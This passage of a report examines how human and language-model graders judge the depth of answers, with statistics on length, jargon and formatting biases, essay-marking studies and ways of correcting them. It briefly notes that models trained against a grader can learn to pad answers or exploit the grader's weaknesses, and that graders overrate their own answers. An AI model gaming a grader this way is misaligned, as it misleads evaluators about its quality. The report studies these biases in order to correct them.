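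The samples in these experiments were small, and most of the main differences would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test, though they were all in the same direction. The readers also judged the author or the application, not the depth of an answer. Oppenheimer deliberately used needlessly long words, and he warns that a long word is sometimes the most precise one and that experts might take a lack of jargon as a sign that the author is an outsider.

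*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but could also make them more satisfying, because laypeople assumed that it filled gaps in otherwise incomplete explanations. Earlier research had disagreed about whether jargon helps or harms an explanation, according to *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, by the same two researchers.

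These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on what the reader knows. A reader who knows both "use" and "utilise" can see that the longer word adds nothing, but one who doesn't know what "specular reflection" means may suppose that it supplies the missing step in answer B. So a physicist could give answer B a lower grade because of the term, while someone who has forgotten their school physics could give it a higher one. This would also fit the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience, which impressed novices more than experts.

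Readers can even find depth in sentences that have no meaning. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people how profound the sentences were. Some people were more inclined than others to call them profound. According to the University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound* (2015), the researchers conclude that a bias towards accepting statements as true may be an important part of the explanation. Graders usually have some protection that these participants lacked, because they read an answer alongside its question, and "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" sounds much less profound as an explanation of why mirrors seem to swap left and right.

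Telling graders to ignore a feature can make them overcompensate. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, 27 students read a personal statement, some of them in a copy made faint by low toner. Those who read the faint copy rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the clear copy, apparently because they allowed too much for bad printing that plainly had nothing to do with the author. Graders warned about long answers might likewise mark down those that deserve their length. Cruz and Lombrozo found a more promising remedy. People who first tried to explain the phenomenon themselves were less inclined to overrate poor explanations that contained jargon.

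### Padding and cutting answers for model graders

Language models allow a cleaner experiment because a model grader can judge many versions of the same answer without remembering the others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, a complete answer was paired with a version cut to about 40 per cent of its length. A grader that favours length will always choose the longer answer, while one that favours completeness will choose it only in the second set.

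Soumik measured each grader's preference for padded answers as the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the grader always chose the padded answer. The scores were 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five preferred the complete answer to the cut one, with accuracy between 88 and 100 per cent.

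So three of these graders favoured padded answers, but all five could recognise a badly incomplete one. The cut answers are a fairly easy test, though, because cutting more than half of a text removes much besides depth. With only 50 pairs, the negative result for Claude could easily be due to chance, although the two largest positive results could not. The models are also no longer current. The direction of the bias differs between graders, so a correction that suits one may be wrong for another.

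Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds features such as headings and bullet points. Three graders preferred markdown by between 0.68 and 0.76 on the same kind of scale, Llama by 0.40 and GPT-4o by 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human graders chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this preference in some cases, but none of the methods Soumik tried reduced the preference for padding in every model.

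The effects are usually smaller when a grader scores one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made small changes that didn't affect the facts or logic. Seven model graders scored them from 1 to 10. The table gives average results across the nine benchmarks for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model and one of the more easily influenced.

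| Change to the answer | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| A few explanatory or transitional phrases added | +0.16 |
| A few neutral, scholarly terms added | +0.17 |
| An academic-style citation added | +0.02 |
| The label "GPT-4:" at the start | +0.01 |
| The label "GPT-2:" at the start | −0.38 |
| A note that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |

Length, scholarly vocabulary and citations raised scores very little. The largest gain came from a note claiming the answer was polished. The model gave no credit for an impressive source but took off more than a third of a point for an outdated one. Unfavourable changes affected all seven graders more than favourable ones did. They lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while even the kinds of favourable change that tended to raise scores added no more than 0.24. The GPT-4.1 grader was the least affected by both. These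 benchmarks consist largely of questions with a correct answer, such as school mathematics, where style matters less, so the effects could be larger for open questions that call for depth.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, also found that graders with a detailed rubric did not reward padding. GPT-4o gave clean answers an average of 9.12, verbose answers 8.78, and answers with a wrong or irrelevant reference only 3.94. But Gao and colleagues say they kept a changed answer only if a GPT-4o grader had already given it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94. The small penalty for verbosity is therefore more believable than the large one for references.

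For whole essays, the Cambridge team found that models relied on length more than people did. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, in which six GPT and Llama models graded more than 5,000 essays by school pupils and learners of English. Human scores rose substantially with length. The models tended to give higher scores than people did to short, underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to long, well-developed ones with small errors in spelling or grammar.

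This pattern may have a simpler cause. The models avoided the ends of the scale, so they gave weak essays higher marks than people did and strong essays lower marks. Since the weak essays were mostly short and the strong ones mostly long, this alone would make the models appear to favor short essays. Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays with the largest disagreements and found that the models' comments on the strong ones often criticized minor errors. That is better evidence that surface errors lowered the marks, although a model's comments may not reveal what produced its score. In a separate analysis, essays with more praise in the comments got higher scores, but the analysis did not show what in the essays had earned the praise.

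### Holding length fixed

Suppose a team has a grader's scores for 500 answers, the answers' word counts, and a separate measure of depth from people who know the questions well. The scores correlate at 0.6 with length and 0.5 with depth, and depth and length correlate at 0.5. A partial correlation estimates how closely the scores would follow depth if all the answers were the same length.

The team first uses a straight line to predict each score from the answer's length, and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores. It does the same for depth, and then correlates the two sets of differences. There is also a formula that gives the result directly, in which s stands for score, d for depth and l for length:

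partial correlation = (r_sd − r_sl × r_dl) / √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_dl²))

= (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.29.

The scores therefore account for about 8 per cent of the variation in depth among answers of the same length, compared with 25 per cent across all answers. Word count alone correlates with depth as strongly as this grader's scores do.

But a grader that doesn't favour length can also have a low partial correlation. For example, a fair grader's scores might consist of depth plus random error and have a correlation of 0.7 with depth. If the answers are all terse and each extra reason takes an extra sentence, depth and length might have a correlation of 0.9. The scores would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 with length, and their partial correlation with depth, controlling for length, would be only 0.39. Controlling for length over-corrects here because answers of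 the same length are so similar in depth that random error hides most of the remaining differences.

Multiple regression can distinguish the two graders, because it estimates the effects of depth and length on the score together. If we measure everything in standard deviations, the effect of length is

(r_sl − r_sd × r_dl) / (1 − r_dl²).

For the fair grader, the effect of length at a fixed depth is exactly zero. For the first grader it is (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, while the effect of depth is only 0.27. With the first grader, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than another of the same depth will score almost half a standard deviation higher.

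Regression can also overestimate the effect of length if the measure of depth is poor. Suppose another fair grader's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with real depth, and real depth has a correlation of 0.5 with length. If the team measures depth with a single human grader whose reliability is 0.50, the estimated effect of length will be 0.20 instead of zero, because the regression attributes to length some of the real depth that the human grader missed. The same problem could account for part of the effect that Fleckenstein and colleagues found. Averaging the scores of several human graders reduces this error, but if those graders also favor long answers, the regression will underestimate the length bias.

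Even with an accurate estimate, whether to adjust the scores depends on how they will be used. In the first example, subtracting the effect of length would lower the scores' correlation with depth from 0.50 to 0.33, because length was useful evidence of depth. A teacher sorting an ordinary pile of essays might do better to leave the scores alone. But if the scores decide a prize, writers have a reason to pad their answers, and if the scores are used to train a language model, the model can learn to pad. Once answers are padded, length stops being evidence of depth, and uncorrected scores will reward the padding.

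### Rewriting the same answer

A more direct approach is to change an answer's style but not its content. Kobrin and colleagues recommended such an experiment for the SAT, with essays that use the same examples and differ only in length. The table lists changes of this kind to the mirror answers, along with two other changes that should affect a grade for depth.

| Change | Rewritten answer | Correct effect on depth score |
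|---|---|---|
| A, padded | Mirrors are part of everyday life, and many people have wondered about this question. A mirror reverses front and back, not left and right. This is easy to miss at first. We say it swaps left and right because we imagine turning round to face ourselves, and that turn swaps our sides. It is an interesting point to remember. | None |
| A, with jargon | A plane mirror inverts the anteroposterior axis, not the mediolateral one. We attribute mediolateral inversion to it because we imagine rotating to face ourselves, and that rotation transposes our sides. | None |
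| B, put plainly | Light bounces off a flat mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. Hero of Alexandria showed long ago that this is also the shortest way from the object to the mirror to the eye. The light spreads out as if it came from behind the mirror, so we see a copy there, as far back as the object is in front. The copy is upright, the same size and free of the blur that curved mirrors can cause, and people usually say that its left and right are swapped. A mirror that curves inwards gives an upright copy only when the object is close to it. | None |
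| A, with another step | Answer A, followed by: Someone who imagined turning head over heels instead would say that mirrors swap up and down. | Rise |
| A, cut | A mirror reverses front and back, not left and right. | Fall |

The padding might fairly lower a mark for style, but it shouldn't change a mark for depth. The plain version of answer B should still get a low mark, because it doesn't address the question either. If it scores much lower than the original version, the grader was probably giving credit for the terminology.

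The rewriter has to be careful not to add or remove ideas. For example, if the version with jargon changes "turning round" to "rotating about the vertical axis", a grader could reasonably give it extra credit, because naming the axis comes close to explaining why people report a swap of left and right and not of up and down. Such changes can look harmless, so someone who knows the question should check every rewrite before grading starts. Different people should grade the original and the rewrite, because anyone who sees both will guess what the experiment is about.

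Because one question isn't enough to test a grader, a team could make the same changes to answers to 100 questions and average the difference in score between each rewrite and its original. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average will have a margin of error of about 0.3. The two kinds of change are most informative together. If padding raises the score by 0.8 points on average and a real extra step raises it by 1.0, a writer could gain almost as much from padding as from more reasoning. If the figures are 0.0 and 0.1, the grader barely responds to either change, much like Chen and colleagues' stuck thermometer. Tests that damage the reasoning but leave the style intact can also check whether a grader overlooks reasoning.

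### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval ranks AI systems by how often a model grader prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline system. A system could raise this win rate by writing longer answers, so Yann Dubois and three co-authors introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. Soumik describes it as a correction applied after the grading.

The method adds a term for length to the kind of formula used in comparative judgement. In a simplified form,

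P(system beats baseline) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q + b × d))),

where d is how much longer the system's answer is, b is how strongly length affects the grader's choice, and q is the system's advantage when the answers are equally long. A computer program estimates q and b from all the comparisons, then calculates the win rate with d set to zero. If q is 0.2, b is 0.8 and the system's answers are one unit longer than the baseline's, the system will win 73 per cent of the time. Its length-controlled win rate is only 55 per cent. The full method also allows for the difficulty of each instruction and limits the influence of extreme differences in length.

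Dubois and colleagues reported that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This was good evidence that the corrected scores were closer to what people prefer, but weaker evidence about depth, because the voters may themselves favor length and polish.

Chatbot Arena extended the idea later in 2024 by adding terms for headings, lists and bold text to its own formula. Soumik's results suggest this was worthwhile, since formatting influenced most of the graders more than length did. Soumik recommends removing differences in formatting before grading, which is simpler than estimating their effect afterwards. Soumik also mentions a 2026 method that allows for several confounds at once when combining verdicts from different model graders.

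Xu and colleagues recently recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1-8B while it graded, and used it to predict when an irrelevant, unfavourable cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks that they had not used to develop the method, the method ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a language model that only read the text. This could help a team decide which scores to check by hand, but it requires access to the grader's internal workings, which companies don't usually provide for their best models. It also detects unfairly low scores, not the unfairly high ones that padding might produce.

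Length-controlled win rates can over-correct for the same reason as a partial correlation. If a system writes longer answers when it has more to explain, b will include some of the grader's legitimate preference for fuller explanations, and the correction will remove credit the system deserved. A team could instead estimate b from padded rewrites, which show how much the grader favors length when the ideas stay the same. The team would still need answers of similar length from the systems it compares. If one system always writes three times as much as the other, the win rate at equal length is an extrapolation, and asking both systems for answers of about 200 words would be a better test.

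## Using language models as graders

A language model can cost much less than a specialist and doesn't get tired, but how well it grades depth depends partly on how people set it up.

### Setting up a model grader

The simplest model grader is a chatbot with a prompt that contains the question, the answer and a request for a score. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The grader should consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and should not let length influence its decision. Depth is only one of these six factors, so the verdict is not a grade for depth, and "level of detail" could easily favour answer B to the mirror question.

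A prompt for grading depth should at least include a rubric that defines depth and describes each score in words. There are several other choices to make:

- Examples: the prompt can include answers that people have already graded. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that four examples raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with experts' ratings of summaries from 0.49 to 0.60. But examples also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65 to 55 per cent on a different task, judging emotional support for queer teenagers.
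- Reasoning: the model can write an analysis before it gives a score, or give the score at once.
- Repeated runs: models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Averaging several runs reduces this variation.
- Order: when a model compares two answers, it may favour whichever comes first. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice with the order reversed, and call it a tie if the verdict changes.
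- Several models: a team can average the scores of different models, in the hope that their errors cancel.

Another way to avoid random variation is to calculate the score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next digit. If it gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the score is 7.4.

### Psychology essays at three universities

The Cambridge-led study of 761 psychology essays tested many of these choices. According to OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the project's full report from May 2026, 125 students volunteered essays from formal assessments between 2022 and 2025, covering 87 assignments. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays out of 100.

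OPRAISE wrote 27 prompts for each model by combining three versions of each of three features. Each prompt included the full rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or neither. It also either left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with an explicit instruction not to bunch marks in the middle. Depending on the prompt, the model gave a mark directly, scored each criterion and then combined the scores, or chose a grade band and then a mark within it.

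The team picked the best prompt for each model on 153 of the essays, then used that prompt on all 761. It averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares these averages with the examiners' marks. A band is a British degree class, such as a First or an Upper Second.

| University | Essays | Same band | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
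|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

These figures probably overstate the models' performance slightly, because the 761 essays include those used to choose the prompts and weights. The differences between universities matter more. The same models had nearly twice the band agreement at Cambridge that they had at Manchester Metropolitan, so the Cambridge results alone could mislead another university. OPRAISE does not establish the cause, which could be the assignments, the students or local marking habits, and recommends that each university test a model on its own essays.

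The models were much more consistent with themselves. When they marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. They also agreed well with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for the three models and a QWK above 0.74 for every pair. The 0.91 is probably the reliability of the three models' average mark. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single model's reliability would then be about 0.77, which fits the figures for pairs. Even so, all three models chose the same band for only 56 per cent of essays.

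Every model's marks were closer to the middle of the range than the examiners' marks. On average, the models gave several points less to essays that examiners had marked at 75 and several points more to essays marked at 50. The spread of the models' marks ranged from 47 per cent of the examiners' spread, for Gemini at Cambridge, to 82 per cent, for Claude at Nottingham. The spread was narrower even with the best prompts, which makes the models least accurate for the best and worst essays.

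The models' marks also rose with the range of different words in an essay. This had a small to medium effect on the combined mark, mostly because of Gemini and Claude. Length, long or complex sentences, and words that connect ideas had smaller positive effects. The examiners' marks had almost no relationship with any of these features.

A smaller study of bioscience essays found the same narrowing of the range of marks. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate essays against seven criteria. They gave weak essays higher marks than humans did and strong essays lower ones, and in one case differed from the human marker by 40 marks out of 100. The overall marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but the marks for individual criteria differed considerably. Errors on separate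 criteria can cancel out in an overall mark, so a model may grade depth unreliably even when its overall marks are close to human ones.

### Why averaging models leaves a shared bias in place

OPRAISE used models from three companies, partly so that their errors would be less alike. But all of the models squeezed their scores into a narrow range, so combining them did not correct this.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each model's marks have a typical error of s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c. The typical error of the average of k models is then

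s × √(c + (1 − c)/k).

If one model's typical error, s, is 6 marks and the models' errors are unrelated, averaging three models reduces the typical error to about 3.5 marks, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, three models reduce it only to 5.4 and 100 only to 5.0, because averaging does not reduce the part of the error that the models share. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about model graders that mark down correct answers because the reference answer omits them.

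Some shared biases are easy to correct. If the average mark is 60 and a model's marks are spread half as widely as they should be, doubling each mark's distance from the average turns a 65 into a 70. But this leaves the essays in the same order, so an essay that ranks too high because of its vocabulary will still rank too high.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) shows how models can agree on one side of a real dispute. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official rules and a model answer. Three of the strongest models agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, while the examiners reached only 0.36.

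The whole difference came from one of the three questions. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that decided the case, and the marking rules did not cover such answers. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the higher range, and none consistently scored in the lower one.

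This dispute is about depth. The third examiner gave almost no credit for a right answer without the decisive reason, which is a harsh but coherent view. A team that looked only at the models' grades would have seen good agreement and missed this view. The study is small and only one examiner held the stricter view, so it can't show that models generally undervalue decisive reasons.

### How good is the human standard?

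People who favour model graders can reply that examiners' marks are unreliable too. OPRAISE accepts that a routine mark is an imperfect measure of an essay's quality, and notes that agreement between two human markers is often only moderate. It describes the agreement at Cambridge as close to what two human markers would usually reach. But each essay had only one official mark, so nobody knows how far two examiners would have agreed on these essays.

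If the examiners' marks had a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling on agreement with them would be about 0.71, and the 0.65 at Cambridge would be very good. For Manchester Metropolitan's 0.36 to be the ceiling, the examiners' reliability would have to be 0.13, lower than the 0.19 found for single reviewers of science grants. So noise in the human marks could explain most of the disagreement at Cambridge but probably not at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in strictness between examiners could account for some of the rest, because the correlations combine essays from many assignments.

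Noise in the examiners' marks could also partly explain why the models' marks are less spread out. An essay that one examiner marked at 75 was probably a little lucky, and a second examiner would on average mark it lower. With a reliability of 0.50, a perfect grader's marks would have only 71 per cent of the examiners' spread, so Claude's 82 per cent at Nottingham doesn't prove that its grading is at fault. Gemini's 47 per cent at Cambridge is harder to explain by noise, since the reliability would have to be 0.22.

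The reply is weakest for vocabulary. Random error in the examiners' marks would weaken the link between those marks and word range, but it can't explain why the models' marks rose with word range. Perhaps essays with a richer vocabulary were better, and the examiners' marks were too noisy to show it. To find out, someone would have to rewrite essays with a wider or narrower vocabulary but the same content.

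Some model graders match human scores poorly even when the humans agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very weak model, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. Two small model graders, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are much weaker than the best current models, gave the same score three times in a row for 97 and 92 per cent of answers respectively. But their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

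### Rating philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues' ratings of critiques are a better test of whether models can judge the quality of reasoning, because specialists scored each critique against a detailed rubric and discussed scores that differed widely. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues ranked more than 40 models by how well each model ordered critiques of the same position. When a model put two critiques in the wrong order, its error was the difference between their human scores, so ranking a 0.1 above a 0.9 counted far more than ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45.

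GPT-5 had the lowest average error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173, a little over twice GPT-5's. Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, even though training a model to please its users might have made it a worse critic.

The best model, GPT-5, was less accurate than the specialists. On the 52 critiques that several specialists rated, GPT-5's ratings differed from the final human average by 0.169. Each specialist's first ratings differed from that average by 0.127 or less, though the average includes their own later ratings.

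One of Claude Opus 4's largest errors was its grade for the critique that wrongly finds an "ought" in the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. The model gave the critique 0.9, although no rater had gone above 0.05, and praised it for noticing a hidden "ought". That a premise hides an "ought" is a standard objection to arguments of this kind, and the model seems to have given credit for it without checking whether it applied.

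A model could also get many of this test's comparisons right by recognising who wrote each critique, without following the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined an enlarged version of the dataset with two other tests to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The ratings of arguments, the only part that tests grading, count for 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent measures consistency, for example whether a model ever assigns two claims together a higher probability than one of them alone. The remaining 20 per cent comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including ones about interacting with copies of oneself.

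That part now covers 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score about 85. This implies that the experts' average ratings have a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85 squared).

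The ceiling for the whole index is about 91, because the other two parts have ceilings of about 100. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6, which should be compared with 91, not 85. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If that continues, models will start to reach the ceiling for rating arguments around August 2027. At that point, a higher score would no longer show better judgement unless the human ratings also improved.

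### Training a grader on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to make Qwen 3.6-27B a better grader by training it on these ratings. The model had to rate each critique with a single digit and no reasoning. The training target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating, so that training penalised small errors less than large ones.

The most striking results were for critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, with ratings of 0.1 or less.

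| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen gave high scores to bad critiques by both humans and models, but it overrated the model-written ones more often. The dataset's creators had used model graders to help select the model-written critiques, partly because graders overrated them. They had not selected critiques that Qwen in particular overrated, so the selection may explain only some of the difference. The fluency and confidence of the model-written critiques might also contribute.

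The trained model could have learned to penalize the style of model-written text rather than to judge arguments. To test this, the researchers paraphrased critiques that the model had not seen in training, and the improvement remained. Paraphrasing had hardly changed the untrained model's scores either, so exact wording can't explain why that model overrated bad critiques. Both models could still be relying on something that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as the kind of objection that language models tend to raise.

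Training improved the model's grading in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. The trained model closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Mandarin translations, training made the grading worse in two of the five splits. But training four times as long on one split reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

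A few hundred expert ratings were enough for a large improvement, which suggests that models contain more information about the quality of arguments than their ordinary scores reflect. The researchers plan to use such a grader to train models to write better arguments. They expect those models to exploit the grader's weaknesses, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whether reasoning before scoring helps

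Early evidence was mixed on whether model graders do better when they reason before giving a score. Calderon and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step made graders worse in 45 per cent of cases. For philosophical arguments, Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models' extended "thinking" modes sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The later experiment with Qwen found a clearer benefit for a stronger model.

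| Model | Source | Error with less reasoning | Error with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | 0.065 | 0.050 |

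These apparently contradictory results may be compatible. In 2025, even the models with thinking switched off wrote a step-by-step analysis before scoring, so that experiment compared some reasoning with more of it. The later experiment compared reasoning with none. Some reasoning may help while additional reasoning adds little.

Newer models may also have learned to reason better about questions without a checkable answer. Cooper and colleagues suspected in 2025 that thinking didn't help because companies trained it mainly on mathematics and programming. The later evidence is too limited to show whether this has changed, because it comes from a small test of two models and all the differences in 2025 were small compared with the margins of error.

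Reasoning reduced Qwen's error by about 8 per cent, while the longest training roughly halved it without any reasoning. A team with a few hundred expert grades might therefore gain more by training a grader than by having it reason for longer.

### Grading questions the model can't answer

A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 160 questions about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then graded pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one.

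The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's choices and the experts' marks. In some runs, GPT-4o also received a reference answer written by itself or by an expert.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without help, GPT-4o graded answers well only when it could answer the question itself. Using its own answers as references made this problem worse, because its answers to the other questions were wrong. An expert's reference answer helped a lot, which suggests that GPT-4o graded poorly on those questions mainly because it lacked the right answer, rather than just because the questions were harder to grade.

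Graders did nearly as well with GPT-4o's reference answers as with the experts' when people had checked GPT-4o's answers and found them correct. But Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning. An incorrect reference can be worse than none, so a person should check model-written references before anyone uses them.

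All of these models are old. Current ones can answer many more questions, so the problem should be rarer, but there is no reason to think it has disappeared. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a grader that checked whether answers contained required elements. It wrongly accepted 10.4 per cent of the absent elements but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present. Mistakes of this kind would give an answer that only hints at the central idea too high a grade for depth.

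Models that do better on an exam are not always better at grading it, though. Eight of the models that graded the Thai bar essays had also taken the exam, and the examiners who marked their answers did not know that any of the candidates were language models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that the models that scored lower followed the majority of examiners more closely on the disputed answers. This doesn't contradict Krumdick and colleagues, who compared a model's performance on different questions and had clear right answers to check it against. On the disputed essays, the majority could be wrong.

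Depth is also harder to grade against a reference answer because a question can have several deep answers. A reference answer to the mirror question that mentioned only the imagined turn would help a grader see what answer B lacks. But a grader that relied on it too closely might mark down Cox's explanation, which doesn't require imagining a turn. Checklists have the same drawback.

The same lack of knowledge may explain part of self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The gap was particularly large when the grader had no reference answer or had written it itself, and an expert's reference reduced the gap. A model that gets a question wrong will probably make the same mistake when grading the answer, even if it doesn't recognise the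 answer as its own. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that compares several companies' models shouldn't rely on a grader made by one of those companies.

### Comparative judgement by models

Models can also grade by choosing the better of two answers, which avoids the problem of squeezed marks because the grader never gives a mark. No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, has used models this way for about a year, together with human judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), its director of education and chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that when two people compare the same pair of creative writing pieces, they choose the same one about 85 per cent of the time, while models agree with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time.

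These figures imply that the models are nearly as good as a human judge. Suppose people make independent mistakes and every pair is equally difficult. Two people who agree 85 per cent of the time must each choose the better piece about 92 per cent of the time. A model that agrees with them 82.5 per cent of the time would be right about 89 per cent of the time. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and people can share a bias, so this is only a rough guide.

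Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that agreement among the models proves little, and give the example of a grader that measures only length. As further evidence, they report that a child's results in one session correlate with those in the next about as strongly when models judge as when people do. The models' results also show writing improving quickly in the early years of school and then more slowly, which matches earlier research. But neither result rules out a preference for length, because older children write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably write a lot in the next.

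Better evidence comes from reading the cases where people and models strongly disagreed. Christodoulou does this after every assessment, and finds that most of them happened because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. She has also looked for ways to trick the models into giving undeserved top marks and has not really found any. But she and Wheadon have an interest in the method's success, and some models in the padding tests preferred longer answers that added nothing new. Christodoulou and Wheadon's evidence also comes from children's writing, where even the best piece is rarely beyond the judge's understanding, so it may not carry over to specialised questions.

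### Testing whether a model can replace a human grader

Calderon and colleagues propose a formal way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a human grader, which these figures don't establish. In their alternative annotator test, at least three people and the model grade the same 50 to 100 answers. The test measures whether the model represents the group at least as well as one of its members does.

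Suppose Anna, Ben and a third grader, Carla, score 100 answers. To compare the model with Anna, the team checks whose score for each answer is closer to Ben's and Carla's. The model is closer on 35 answers, Anna is closer on 30, and they tie on 35. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Anna on 70 per cent of the answers, and Anna at least as well as the model on 65 per cent.

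Because models are cheaper than people, the test counts a model as beating a person if it is less than 20 percentage points behind an expert, or less than 10 behind a crowdworker. If Anna is an expert, these results are enough to show that the model is less than 20 points behind her, so it counts as beating her. The team then repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, correcting for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

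A larger allowance for experts makes sense on cost grounds, but it also makes the test easier for a model to pass when it is compared with experts, whose judgement matters most for depth. A model could be somewhat worse than every expert and still pass if the team graded enough answers.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the time on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Whether a model passed depended heavily on the quality it was grading. When the models judged the emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity but failed on four other qualities, which often required more understanding of the context.

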